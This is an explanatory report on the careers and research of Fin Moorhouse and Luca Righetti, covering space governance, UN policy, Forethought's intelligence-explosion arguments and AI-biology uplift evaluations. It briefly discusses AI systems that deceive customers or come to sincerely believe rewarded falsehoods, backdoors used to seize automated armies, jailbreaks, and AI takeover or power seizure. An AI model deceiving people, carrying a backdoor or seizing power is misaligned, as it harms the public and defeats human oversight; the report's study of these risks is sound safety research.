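# The research careers of Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea

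## Who are Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, and how did they become researchers?

Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti are researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI. They also host Hear This Idea, an interview podcast they started as undergraduates at the University of Cambridge, where Moorhouse studied philosophy and Righetti studied economics. The EA Forum's *Hear This Idea* entry dates the launch to December 2019, but the oldest items in the podcast's feed, a trailer and four interviews, were uploaded within five minutes on 25 January 2020, apparently as a backlog. In the trailer, Moorhouse and Righetti said that universities are full of academics with fascinating things to say, and that their work deserves an audience outside the lecture hall. They also said they wanted an excuse to talk to interesting people for an hour. Each interview came with a written article of links and reading,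 and most guests came from philosophy and the social sciences because the hosts were studying those subjects.

The trailer notes don't mention effective altruism, but on his Effective Altruism Forum profile (finm), Moorhouse now describes the show as a podcast about it. Both he and Righetti have worked at organisations that grew up around the movement, so its main ideas need a short introduction.

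Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Moorhouse later worked for one of its founders, the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord. Ord first worked on global poverty and started Giving What We Can, whose members, according to Edge's *Toby Ord*, have pledged more than $1.4 billion to highly effective charities. He and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, then became the best-known advocates of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Someone who wants to do the most good can easily arrive at this view, because if future people matter as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then anything that durably improves the whole future does a great deal of good. But it is hard to know which actions today will still make a difference in several centuries.

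Longtermists' best answer to that is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Extinction is about as permanent as an effect can be, so someone who prevents it has certainly changed the long-run future.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Both hosts went from Cambridge to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), who worked there, wrote that researchers looked for important questions that academia was ignoring, showed that progress was possible, drew other people in, and then moved on. AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its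 chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). AI was well established at FHI by the time Moorhouse and Righetti arrived, but a junior researcher could still work on other subjects, such as space law.

Any comparison between their jobs and their guests depends on when they joined FHI. Neither man's biographies give a start date, but other documents narrow it down. Both were still undergraduates in December 2019, so neither is likely to have graduated before the summer of 2020. CJLPA's contributor profile, *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, lists both as research scholars at FHI and has Righetti's post as an adviser to the UK government's Office for AI still in the future. He had finished that post by the time he joined the funder Open Philanthropy, which Open Philanthropy's *Luca Righetti* dates to December 2021. So both men very probably started at FHI between the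 summer of 2020 and the autumn of 2021. That window is too wide to tie any single episode from those months to the new job, but both men were still students when they made the episodes from the first half of 2020.

Righetti's stay was short, a year and a half at the very most. Moorhouse was still a research scholar at Oxford in January 2023.

### Moorhouse on governing outer space

At FHI, Moorhouse assisted Ord and wrote about existential risks, pandemics and space. He wrote most fully about space in *Space governance* (Moorhouse, 2022), a profile published that February. In it he made the case for space governance on the website of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The current version includes figures from mid-2025.

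Moorhouse starts from launch prices. Sending a kilogram into space cost roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy; SpaceX hopes to reach about $10. If the trend continues, people might one day settle beyond Earth, and in the very long run almost everyone might live there. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, while stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer. A future that large could go wonderfully or horribly, and he thinks the outcome would depend a lot on governance, much as differences between countries do now.

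That argument implies that governing space is important, but not that it is urgent. As he points out, it is urgent only if the way people govern space in the long run depends, somewhat predictably, on what they do in the next few decades. He sketches two ways this could happen. In the slow version, settlements grow over a century or more while an early founding document stays in force, as the US Constitution did while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. (He concedes in a footnote that most constitutions don't last nearly long enough.) In the fast version, somebody launches small probes that build settlements and copies of themselves from whatever they find. A single burst of launches might then settle most of the places anyone will ever reach, under the values and rules of whoever sent the probes, and this could be very difficult to reverse. He suggests, among other things,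 an agreement that every uncrewed mission must be able to respond to messages from Earth after it leaves.

A second argument, which doesn't depend on probes, is that arms control in orbit would make war between great powers on Earth less likely. Armed forces rely on satellites to warn them of missile launches and nuclear explosions. A country that suddenly loses those satellites can't tell whether it is under attack, and it may escalate based on a guess. India, China, the United States and Russia are all developing weapons that can disable satellites, and no treaty bans or controls these weapons. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, but more people already work on the problem it raises. Moorhouse estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and that fewer than five of them study it from a longtermist point of view.

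He also thinks the remote questions might be easier to settle than the near ones, because a government has little to gain or lose from a rule about who may own planets around other stars. It can vote generously at little risk to itself, and doing so is an easy way to signal that it means to cooperate. He grants that such an agreement might not survive until it mattered.

The objections in the profile are serious. Later decisions may undo whatever diplomats agree now, and rules written early may be worse than rules written later by people who know more. The objection most relevant to Moorhouse's own career concerns AI. Settling space rapidly probably requires very advanced AI, which will probably come first and could upend the political order that any space treaty relies on. Someone who accepts these points should arguably work on AI instead. 80,000 Hours ranks space governance below its top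 priorities. According to *Space governance is not a cause area*, a later forum post, the subject was "briefly trendy" among effective altruists and now comes up less often.

### Moorhouse and the United Nations

Moorhouse's published work on the United Nations (UN) began with a summary of one of its reports and later included advice for governments. In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General published *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed, among many other things, a special envoy and a declaration for future generations. Ord had advised the UN on the report. Moorhouse and Avital Balwit, a colleague at FHI, explained it to effective altruists in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (2021).

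The advice came in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief published in January 2023 that Moorhouse wrote with Ord, the Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale and Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the think tank New America. They urged governments to keep the declaration short and resist adding every pet issue. They said "future generations" should mean everyone not yet born, however distant, and not today's young people. They proposed including a choice if its effects are important and last far into the future, and if humanity has some collective control over them. They ended up with four themes: sustainability, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development.

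Much of their reasoning would appeal to someone with no interest in longtermism. Before COVID-19, the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics, while projections of the economic damage from COVID-19 exceed $50 trillion. They also argued that a country that reduces an existential risk pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country and every later generation, so each country has reason to do too little. They wanted an envoy or high commissioner to represent future people, and a forum for governments to compare methods.

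Most of this happened, at least on paper. The United Nations proposed an envoy, a declaration and a forum in its own brief. At a summit in September 2024, governments adopted a Pact for the Future and a declaration on future generations. It is hard to say how much credit Moorhouse and his co-authors deserve, because the Secretary-General's 2021 report already included the envoy and the declaration. The Club of Rome's *With climate change now at our doors* (2024) said in its headline that the pact "fails to safeguard future generations".

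### Righetti and "Truthful AI"

Righetti's early work was further from AI. It included research on climate change with the Oxford Martin School, an Oxford centre for research on global problems. He also worked on institutional design with the Simon Institute and on cyberspace with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The clearest record of his work at FHI is a long paper from October 2021, on which he is the seventh of eight authors. His position in the list suggests that he helped with the paper's proposal more than he shaped it.

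Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote *Truthful AI* in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the leading example of a language model was GPT-3. GPT-3 would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but the paper is more concerned with systems that sell things. Such a system will pick the sentences that lead to a sale, and if nothing in its training favours truth, many of those may be false. It could tell a different lie to each of millions of customers without anyone having meant to deceive them. This is a problem for existing law and custom, which often treat lying as a matter of intent.

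They proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness (what a system says is true) rather than honesty (it says what it believes). They argued that it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, whereas people can often check a statement against the world. They also saw a loophole in an honesty standard. If false statements bring rewards, training may produce a system that sincerely believes them and so passes every honesty test. They called this "strategic delusion".

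No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues suggested a narrower rule, that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false, so the standard would become stricter as the technology improved. Certifiers would assess whether a system was reliably truthful, adjudicators would rule on challenged statements, and developers would train models on carefully chosen text and on human judgements of what is true. They thought AI could be held to a stricter standard than people, partly because it is easier to monitor and partly because few would defend its right to lie.

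The danger is that whoever rules on truth could use that power for censorship and propaganda. To reduce it, the authors recommended that the rules catch only egregious untruths and leave AI systems free to put forward unorthodox theories. Some danger remains, because somebody still has to decide what is egregious. Developers have since taken up much of the technical half of the proposal, training models on human feedback and testing them for factual accuracy, but no general system of certifiers and adjudicators for AI statements is publicly known to have followed.

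### After FHI

Righetti next worked at Open Philanthropy, which gives away money according to effective altruist principles and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It was also a major donor to FHI and 80,000 Hours, as Moorhouse disclosed in a footnote to his space profile. Righetti then moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. He is a Senior Research Fellow there and, according to his GovAI staff page, *Luca Righetti*, leads a team on national security risks from advanced AI. Most of his published work is now on how people might misuse AI, especially in biology.

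Righetti describes two further roles in his MATS mentor profile, *Luca Righetti*. At METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, he helps make evaluations and developers' safety reports more rigorous. He also holds a senior position at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions about important events.

At some point after January 2023, Moorhouse joined Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on where to give. He worked there as an analyst on "various research projects", which Longview Philanthropy's *Fin Moorhouse* does not describe further. The hosts kept the podcast separate from their work as they changed jobs, and the Hear This Idea website calls it an entirely personal project with no affiliation to their employers.

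Moorhouse is now at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle the transition to advanced AI. It sounds a lot like FHI, whose ethos Sandberg saw as in line with a question from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the important problems in your field, and why aren't you working on them? Writing as finm, Moorhouse has said that Forethought's broad remit makes the same question hard to avoid, which he finds uncomfortable and motivating. He added that Forethought doesn't train people for a set career, and that he worries about its culture becoming too insular. The earliest article listed on his Forethought page is "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", which he wrote with MacAskill and published on 11 March 2025.

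## What has Fin Moorhouse argued at Forethought?

At Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill have argued that AI could soon bring a hundred years' worth of new technology in ten, and that governments and AI companies should start preparing now (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would bring many problems at about the same time, including a serious risk of losing control of AI. They reject the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect an intelligence explosion, that everything depends on alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On the "all or nothing" view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and if it succeeds, the AI systems can solve every other problem.

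To show how fast that would be, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Most of their worries arise because technology would speed up while people would not.

### Fitting a century into a decade

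MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers it could stand in for, grows much faster. Each year developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Multiplying 4.5 by 3 gives 13.5, which they treat as "over 10". They assume that all of this goes into reducing the computing power needed to run models, so that the same chips can run ten times as many copies. The supply of computing power for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the "AI population" could grow 25-fold every year (10 × 2.5).

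They call this 600 times faster than human research, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. This somewhat overstates the gap. Growing 25-fold a year means doubling about every two and a half months, while growing 4% a year means doubling about every 18 years, so the gap is roughly 80-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that better training makes models cheaper to run is also less secure than it looks. Their main evidence is that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell about 500-fold in under three years. But they calculate in a footnote that halving a model's running costs should take four times as much effective training, not twice as much. By that rule, a tenfold increase in effective training cuts running costs only about threefold, and the AI population grows about 8-fold a year. Their conclusion still holds, because their conservative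 scenario needs only 5-fold growth.

That scenario and a more aggressive one cover the decade after AI research effort has caught up with human research effort:

| Growth per year | Current trend | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5x | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
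| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the aggressive scenario, AI systems improve their own algorithms, the improved systems find further improvements, and progress accelerates without more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a feedback loop roughly even odds. In October 2026, Forethought published a new analysis of how fast and how large it would be.

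They then estimate how much research a century of progress requires, with a standard formula from growth economics:

g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 68%, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Each time technology doubles, the same researchers' rate of progress falls by about four-fifths, because people find the easy ideas first. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must therefore jump 21.5-fold at the start. It must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by about another 29 over ten years. In total, research effort must increase roughly 620-fold.

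A century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, and the conservative scenario supplies 10 million times as much. By the formula, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress. This depends on AI first reaching parity, the point where AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach parity within two decades and could do so well within one.

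### Experiments, chips and data

The formula treats research as pure thought, but researchers also have to run experiments. Drug trials take a fixed amount of time, and extra biologists are of little use without laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress. They reply that total progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics did not advance at all. They add that if experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it makes sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the right experiments and studying the results. AI researchers could also work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes, or master many fields at once.

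To be safe, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They write that even the conservative scenario delivers ten billion-fold growth, but their table gives ten million-fold, which exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand, not a million.

A footnote contains a more damaging version of the objection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose AI researchers start with the work that can be split among many of them. Each extra researcher then has less to do except wait for experiments that must run one after another. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises technological growth to about 20% a year. That leaves little margin over the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade, and the model doesn't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in the footnote that "the case no longer seems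 clear", but in the main text they still call a century in a decade more likely than not. That seems too confident given the footnote.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity becomes a limit, but acknowledges that a shortage of chips or data could hold back growth even with enough electricity. To address this, it offers a conservative scenario in which training runs stop growing altogether. A LessWrong post announcing the paper goes further and claims that progress would be very rapid "even if scaling of compute completely stops". But the conservative scenario still includes a thousandfold increase in the computing power for running models. Without that increase, progress would depend on better algorithms alone, and ten years of 2.5-fold annual improvement in them comes to roughly 10,000-fold,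 which is only just what the paper says is needed.

It is also uncertain whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate, since AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, ask how much AI progress would speed up with a million AI systems that were each better than the best human researcher. They conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to settle it.

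### AI doing AI research in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) bears directly on whether cheap thinking can get more out of scarce experiments. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it on a single chip and reported back, and the model decided what to try next, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job and kept the best human attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

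This is good evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, especially because the experiments ran one after another, the situation in which Trammell's model gives its most pessimistic results. But the quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how long they took, doubles about every 15 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think much more between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the margin of error includes no gain. So it is unclear how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

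They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a newly invented component. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the tasks may not require invention. The tasks also have quick, reliable scores, which real research rarely has. MacAskill and Moorhouse had made the same criticism of the benchmarks of early 2025.

Models do less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported a test that was closer to a real project. Agents got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central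 questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Capabilities have still risen faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures implied. In March 2025 they wrote that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports METR's measurements: a 2024 model could complete tasks that take a skilled human 40 minutes, and an early 2026 model could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. That is just over four doublings, or roughly one every four months. AI companies also already hand over much of their own research to AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic puts the human share of decisions about research direction in the single digits. Anthropic also says that no AI system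 yet designs its own successor without human help.

On this evidence, AI already does some parts of research better than experts and other parts noticeably worse. Parity is probably closer than it looked in early 2025. We can infer much less from this evidence about the decade after parity, when the 10 million-fold growth is supposed to happen.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would significantly affect how good life is, now and in the future. Their list includes AI takeover, engineered pandemics, swarms of insect-sized drones, mass persuasion and competition for resources in space. In his 2022 profile of space governance, Moorhouse conceded that advanced AI would probably come before rapid space settlement and could upend any treaty. He and MacAskill now treat AI as a reason to hurry, because it could make space governance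 an issue for the next few decades rather than later centuries.

They discuss the concentration of power at length. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. If AI systems that obey the dictator did those jobs, nobody would be left to refuse. Democracies would be at risk too, because someone could seize an automated army through a hidden backdoor or with help from insiders at the company that built it. A leading AI company might even build its own army. Power could also concentrate without violence, if one country or company grew faster than the rest and used its lead to claim scarce minerals, patents or territory in space.

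They also worry about how people will treat digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences and interests. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so companies may build enormous numbers of these minds before anyone can tell whether they suffer. The systems' own reports won't settle this, because companies have commercial reasons to shape them. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners of AI workers will find it convenient if those workers deny having feelings and say they enjoy serving.

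MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a society that wanted to treat digital minds well would struggle to write the rules. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, the system that copied itself fastest would win the election. Rights to own property and make contracts might give AI systems less reason to seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly, but might also give them the resources to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't choose between these possibilities, and mainly want more people to study the question before it becomes urgent.

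### Why not leave it to later AI?

An aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would presumably be better at all this than anyone working today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that for some problems. They see little point in searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology for later too.

Other problems come too early to wait for superintelligence to solve them. People could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and they would then control the superintelligence when it arrived. Some remedies also have to start early, because treaties take years to negotiate and whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will have won it beforehand.

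Their most interesting argument is that the United States and China each have reason to promise the other a share of the benefits of superintelligence while both are unsure who will build it first. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has any reason to share, so the promise has to bind the winner. The logic is sound, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and they hope AI itself might help.

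MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals for the present are more ordinary. They want developers to build AI tools that check facts, make forecasts and advise policymakers, and to decide in advance how a model should behave in difficult cases, for example if a president orders it to do something that may be unconstitutional. They want civil servants to be able to use the best models. They suggest that governments could agree on a tripwire that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. Those researchers could also form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, while they still have leverage. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also require broad international consent for any mission beyond the solar system.

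They also want to slow the intelligence explosion down, and one of their suggestions is to start it earlier, because faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. This is in tension with their complaint in the rest of the paper that hardly anyone in power is ready.

### Later papers

Moorhouse and MacAskill published two more essays together in August 2025. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that even among futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe, few would be nearly ideal. On many moral views, humanity would have to get several things right at once, such as the treatment of digital minds and the use of resources in space, and one serious mistake can lose most of the possible value. A rich, free and peaceful world could make such a mistake without noticing, as slave-owning societies did.

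In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people could hit a small target by aiming at it. They doubt that most people would settle on the same moral view, or care enough to act on it, even after long reflection and with more wisdom, more wealth and excellent AI advice. They have more hope for bargaining, since groups that want different things can often each get most of what they want. But bargaining works badly when one group holds nearly all the power, or when some groups get their way by making threats. The target also looks small only on certain moral views. Someone who thinks a world of free and happy people already has most of what matters will consider it fairly easy to hit.

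Forethought lists Moorhouse as the sole author of only one paper, *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (December 2025), on whether debris in orbit could keep others out of space. In January 2026 he and Carlo Leonardo Attubato published *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, which returns to how much anyone can do to improve the long-run future.

Moorhouse combined his research on space and AI in *Will we really put data centers in space?*, written with Aviel Parrack and published in May 2026, after several technology companies had announced plans for data centres in orbit. Elon Musk had predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Parrack and Moorhouse expected it to take longer, but found the idea more practical than many critics assume. Solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and more constant sunlight than panels on Earth, and cooling, which critics often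 call a fatal problem, might even be cheaper in space. But failed chips can't be replaced in orbit, so operators might need about 38% more supporting hardware over five years. Slow links between satellites would probably limit these data centres to running models rather than training them, at least at first. Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbit to hold little of the world's AI computing power before 2030. If SpaceX's Starship stays on schedule, they think orbital data centres could match the cost of today's data centres on the ground within three to five years.

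## What has Luca Righetti's research found about the misuse of AI?

Righetti works mostly on engineered pandemics, one of the grand challenges in MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. He studies how much an AI model would add to what a malicious person can already do, and how to tell. He and his co-authors have found that AI models match top virologists on a written test, but that in mid-2025 the models gave beginners little help in a real laboratory. Experts he helped survey think an epidemic would become several times more likely if AI gained certain abilities.

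Estimating the risk starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what currently stops them. Righetti often considers someone with some scientific education who acts alone and wants to start an epidemic. That person already has textbooks, search engines and YouTube, so a chatbot's ability to answer questions about viruses is weak evidence of added risk. The added risk depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with an AI model than with the other resources they have. The same model might give a beginner a lot of uplift and a professional virologist none, or the reverse.

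AI companies look for uplift with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers alone. A controlled trial is more direct, because researchers compare how well people do with the model to how well others do with only the internet. But trials take months, and Righetti (2026) points out in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

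### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

In autumn 2024, Righetti publicly criticised OpenAI's safety tests of its o1-preview model. OpenAI had concluded that the model could help trained experts plan a chemical or biological attack, but couldn't meaningfully help novices, who lack hands-on laboratory skills. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, a model that could help novices counted as "high" risk, and the company could not release it without extra safeguards. OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released o1-preview, so it relied on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

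Righetti argued that such benchmarks can support a claim of safety only if they are clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly fails them. On the first benchmark, about finding errors in laboratory procedures, o1-preview scored 81%, while experts using Google scored about 79%. On the second, about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, a near-final version scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. Only the third, about planning genetic experiments, showed a clear gap. The model scored 39%, experts scored 60% and random guessing would score 20%, though the experts had specialised software and the model didn't. Righetti said he couldn't tell from the tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

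OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to him publicly, but its position soon changed. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" level (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Zach Stein-Perlman, who had made similar criticisms of AI companies' reports, later noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI's partner on the hands-on test, eventually published a pilot study with ten participants, far too few to settle the matter.

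### STREAM

Righetti could check OpenAI's reasoning only because OpenAI had published more than most of its competitors. He then helped write *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for what companies should disclose. It sets out 28 criteria for the reports that companies publish alongside new models. He and his co-authors consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks.

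Under STREAM, a company should explain which threat a test is relevant to, give an example question, and say what score would rule the danger in or out. It should say how it marked the answers, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and how it tried to get the model's best performance. It should also give the margin of error, compare the model with human experts, and say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

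McCaslin and colleagues compare this with the reporting rules for clinical trials. They also cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions and the tobacco industry as cases where companies used flawed or selective evidence to reassure the public. But STREAM covers only how well a company reports its tests, so a company could get full marks for a bad test if it described the test well.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the STREAM criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they scored, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven. For instance, none gave an example question or stated concretely what would falsify its conclusions.

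Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier, single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

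All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results can't show whether companies follow it. The graders had also all helped write the standard, although they invited the companies to dispute their assessments. It is unclear whether any company has adopted STREAM since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. This suggests that OpenAI tests its models better, but not necessarily that it reports the results better.

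### Forecasting an epidemic

A government can't work out the chance of an epidemic from a benchmark score, even if a company reports it well. In July 2025 Righetti and his co-authors published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

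They then asked how that forecast would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount and that the generalists gave similar answers.

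Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the benchmark, to test o3, and found that AI had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

The experts expected safeguards to lower the risk substantially. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if developers kept their best models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and if the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Achieving all of this would be hard, since several companies release powerful models that anyone can download and modify.

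The experts gave the 1.5% risk figure when most of them thought AI was years away from passing the test, so they may have treated an early pass as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had expected. Once they learned that o3 had already passed, they could reasonably decide instead that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought, so o3's result doesn't imply that the risk is now 1.5%.

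In December 2025, Righetti tried to make the step from test results to risk more explicit in his own report, which GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises. He used historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He estimated that if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, implying an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers reached similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

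One advantage of this approach is that researchers can measure one of its inputs, the number of additional people who can do the laboratory work with AI.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), which has Righetti as one of its two senior authors, measured something close to that. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

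Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed more useful for the intermediate steps. About 69% of those with AI successfully grew human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

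Because so few participants completed the tasks, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Using a pooled model, they estimate that AI adds roughly two percentage points to the completion rate, and perhaps nine at the top of the range. Both figures are below the ten points in Righetti's December scenario. The trial was also easier in some ways than real misuse would be, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately.

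Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied tasks done entirely on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and got a very different result. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In 2024, Righetti had raised the possibility that a novice working with o1-preview could outscore the model alone. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so their results probably differ mostly because answering questions about biology is different from doing it.

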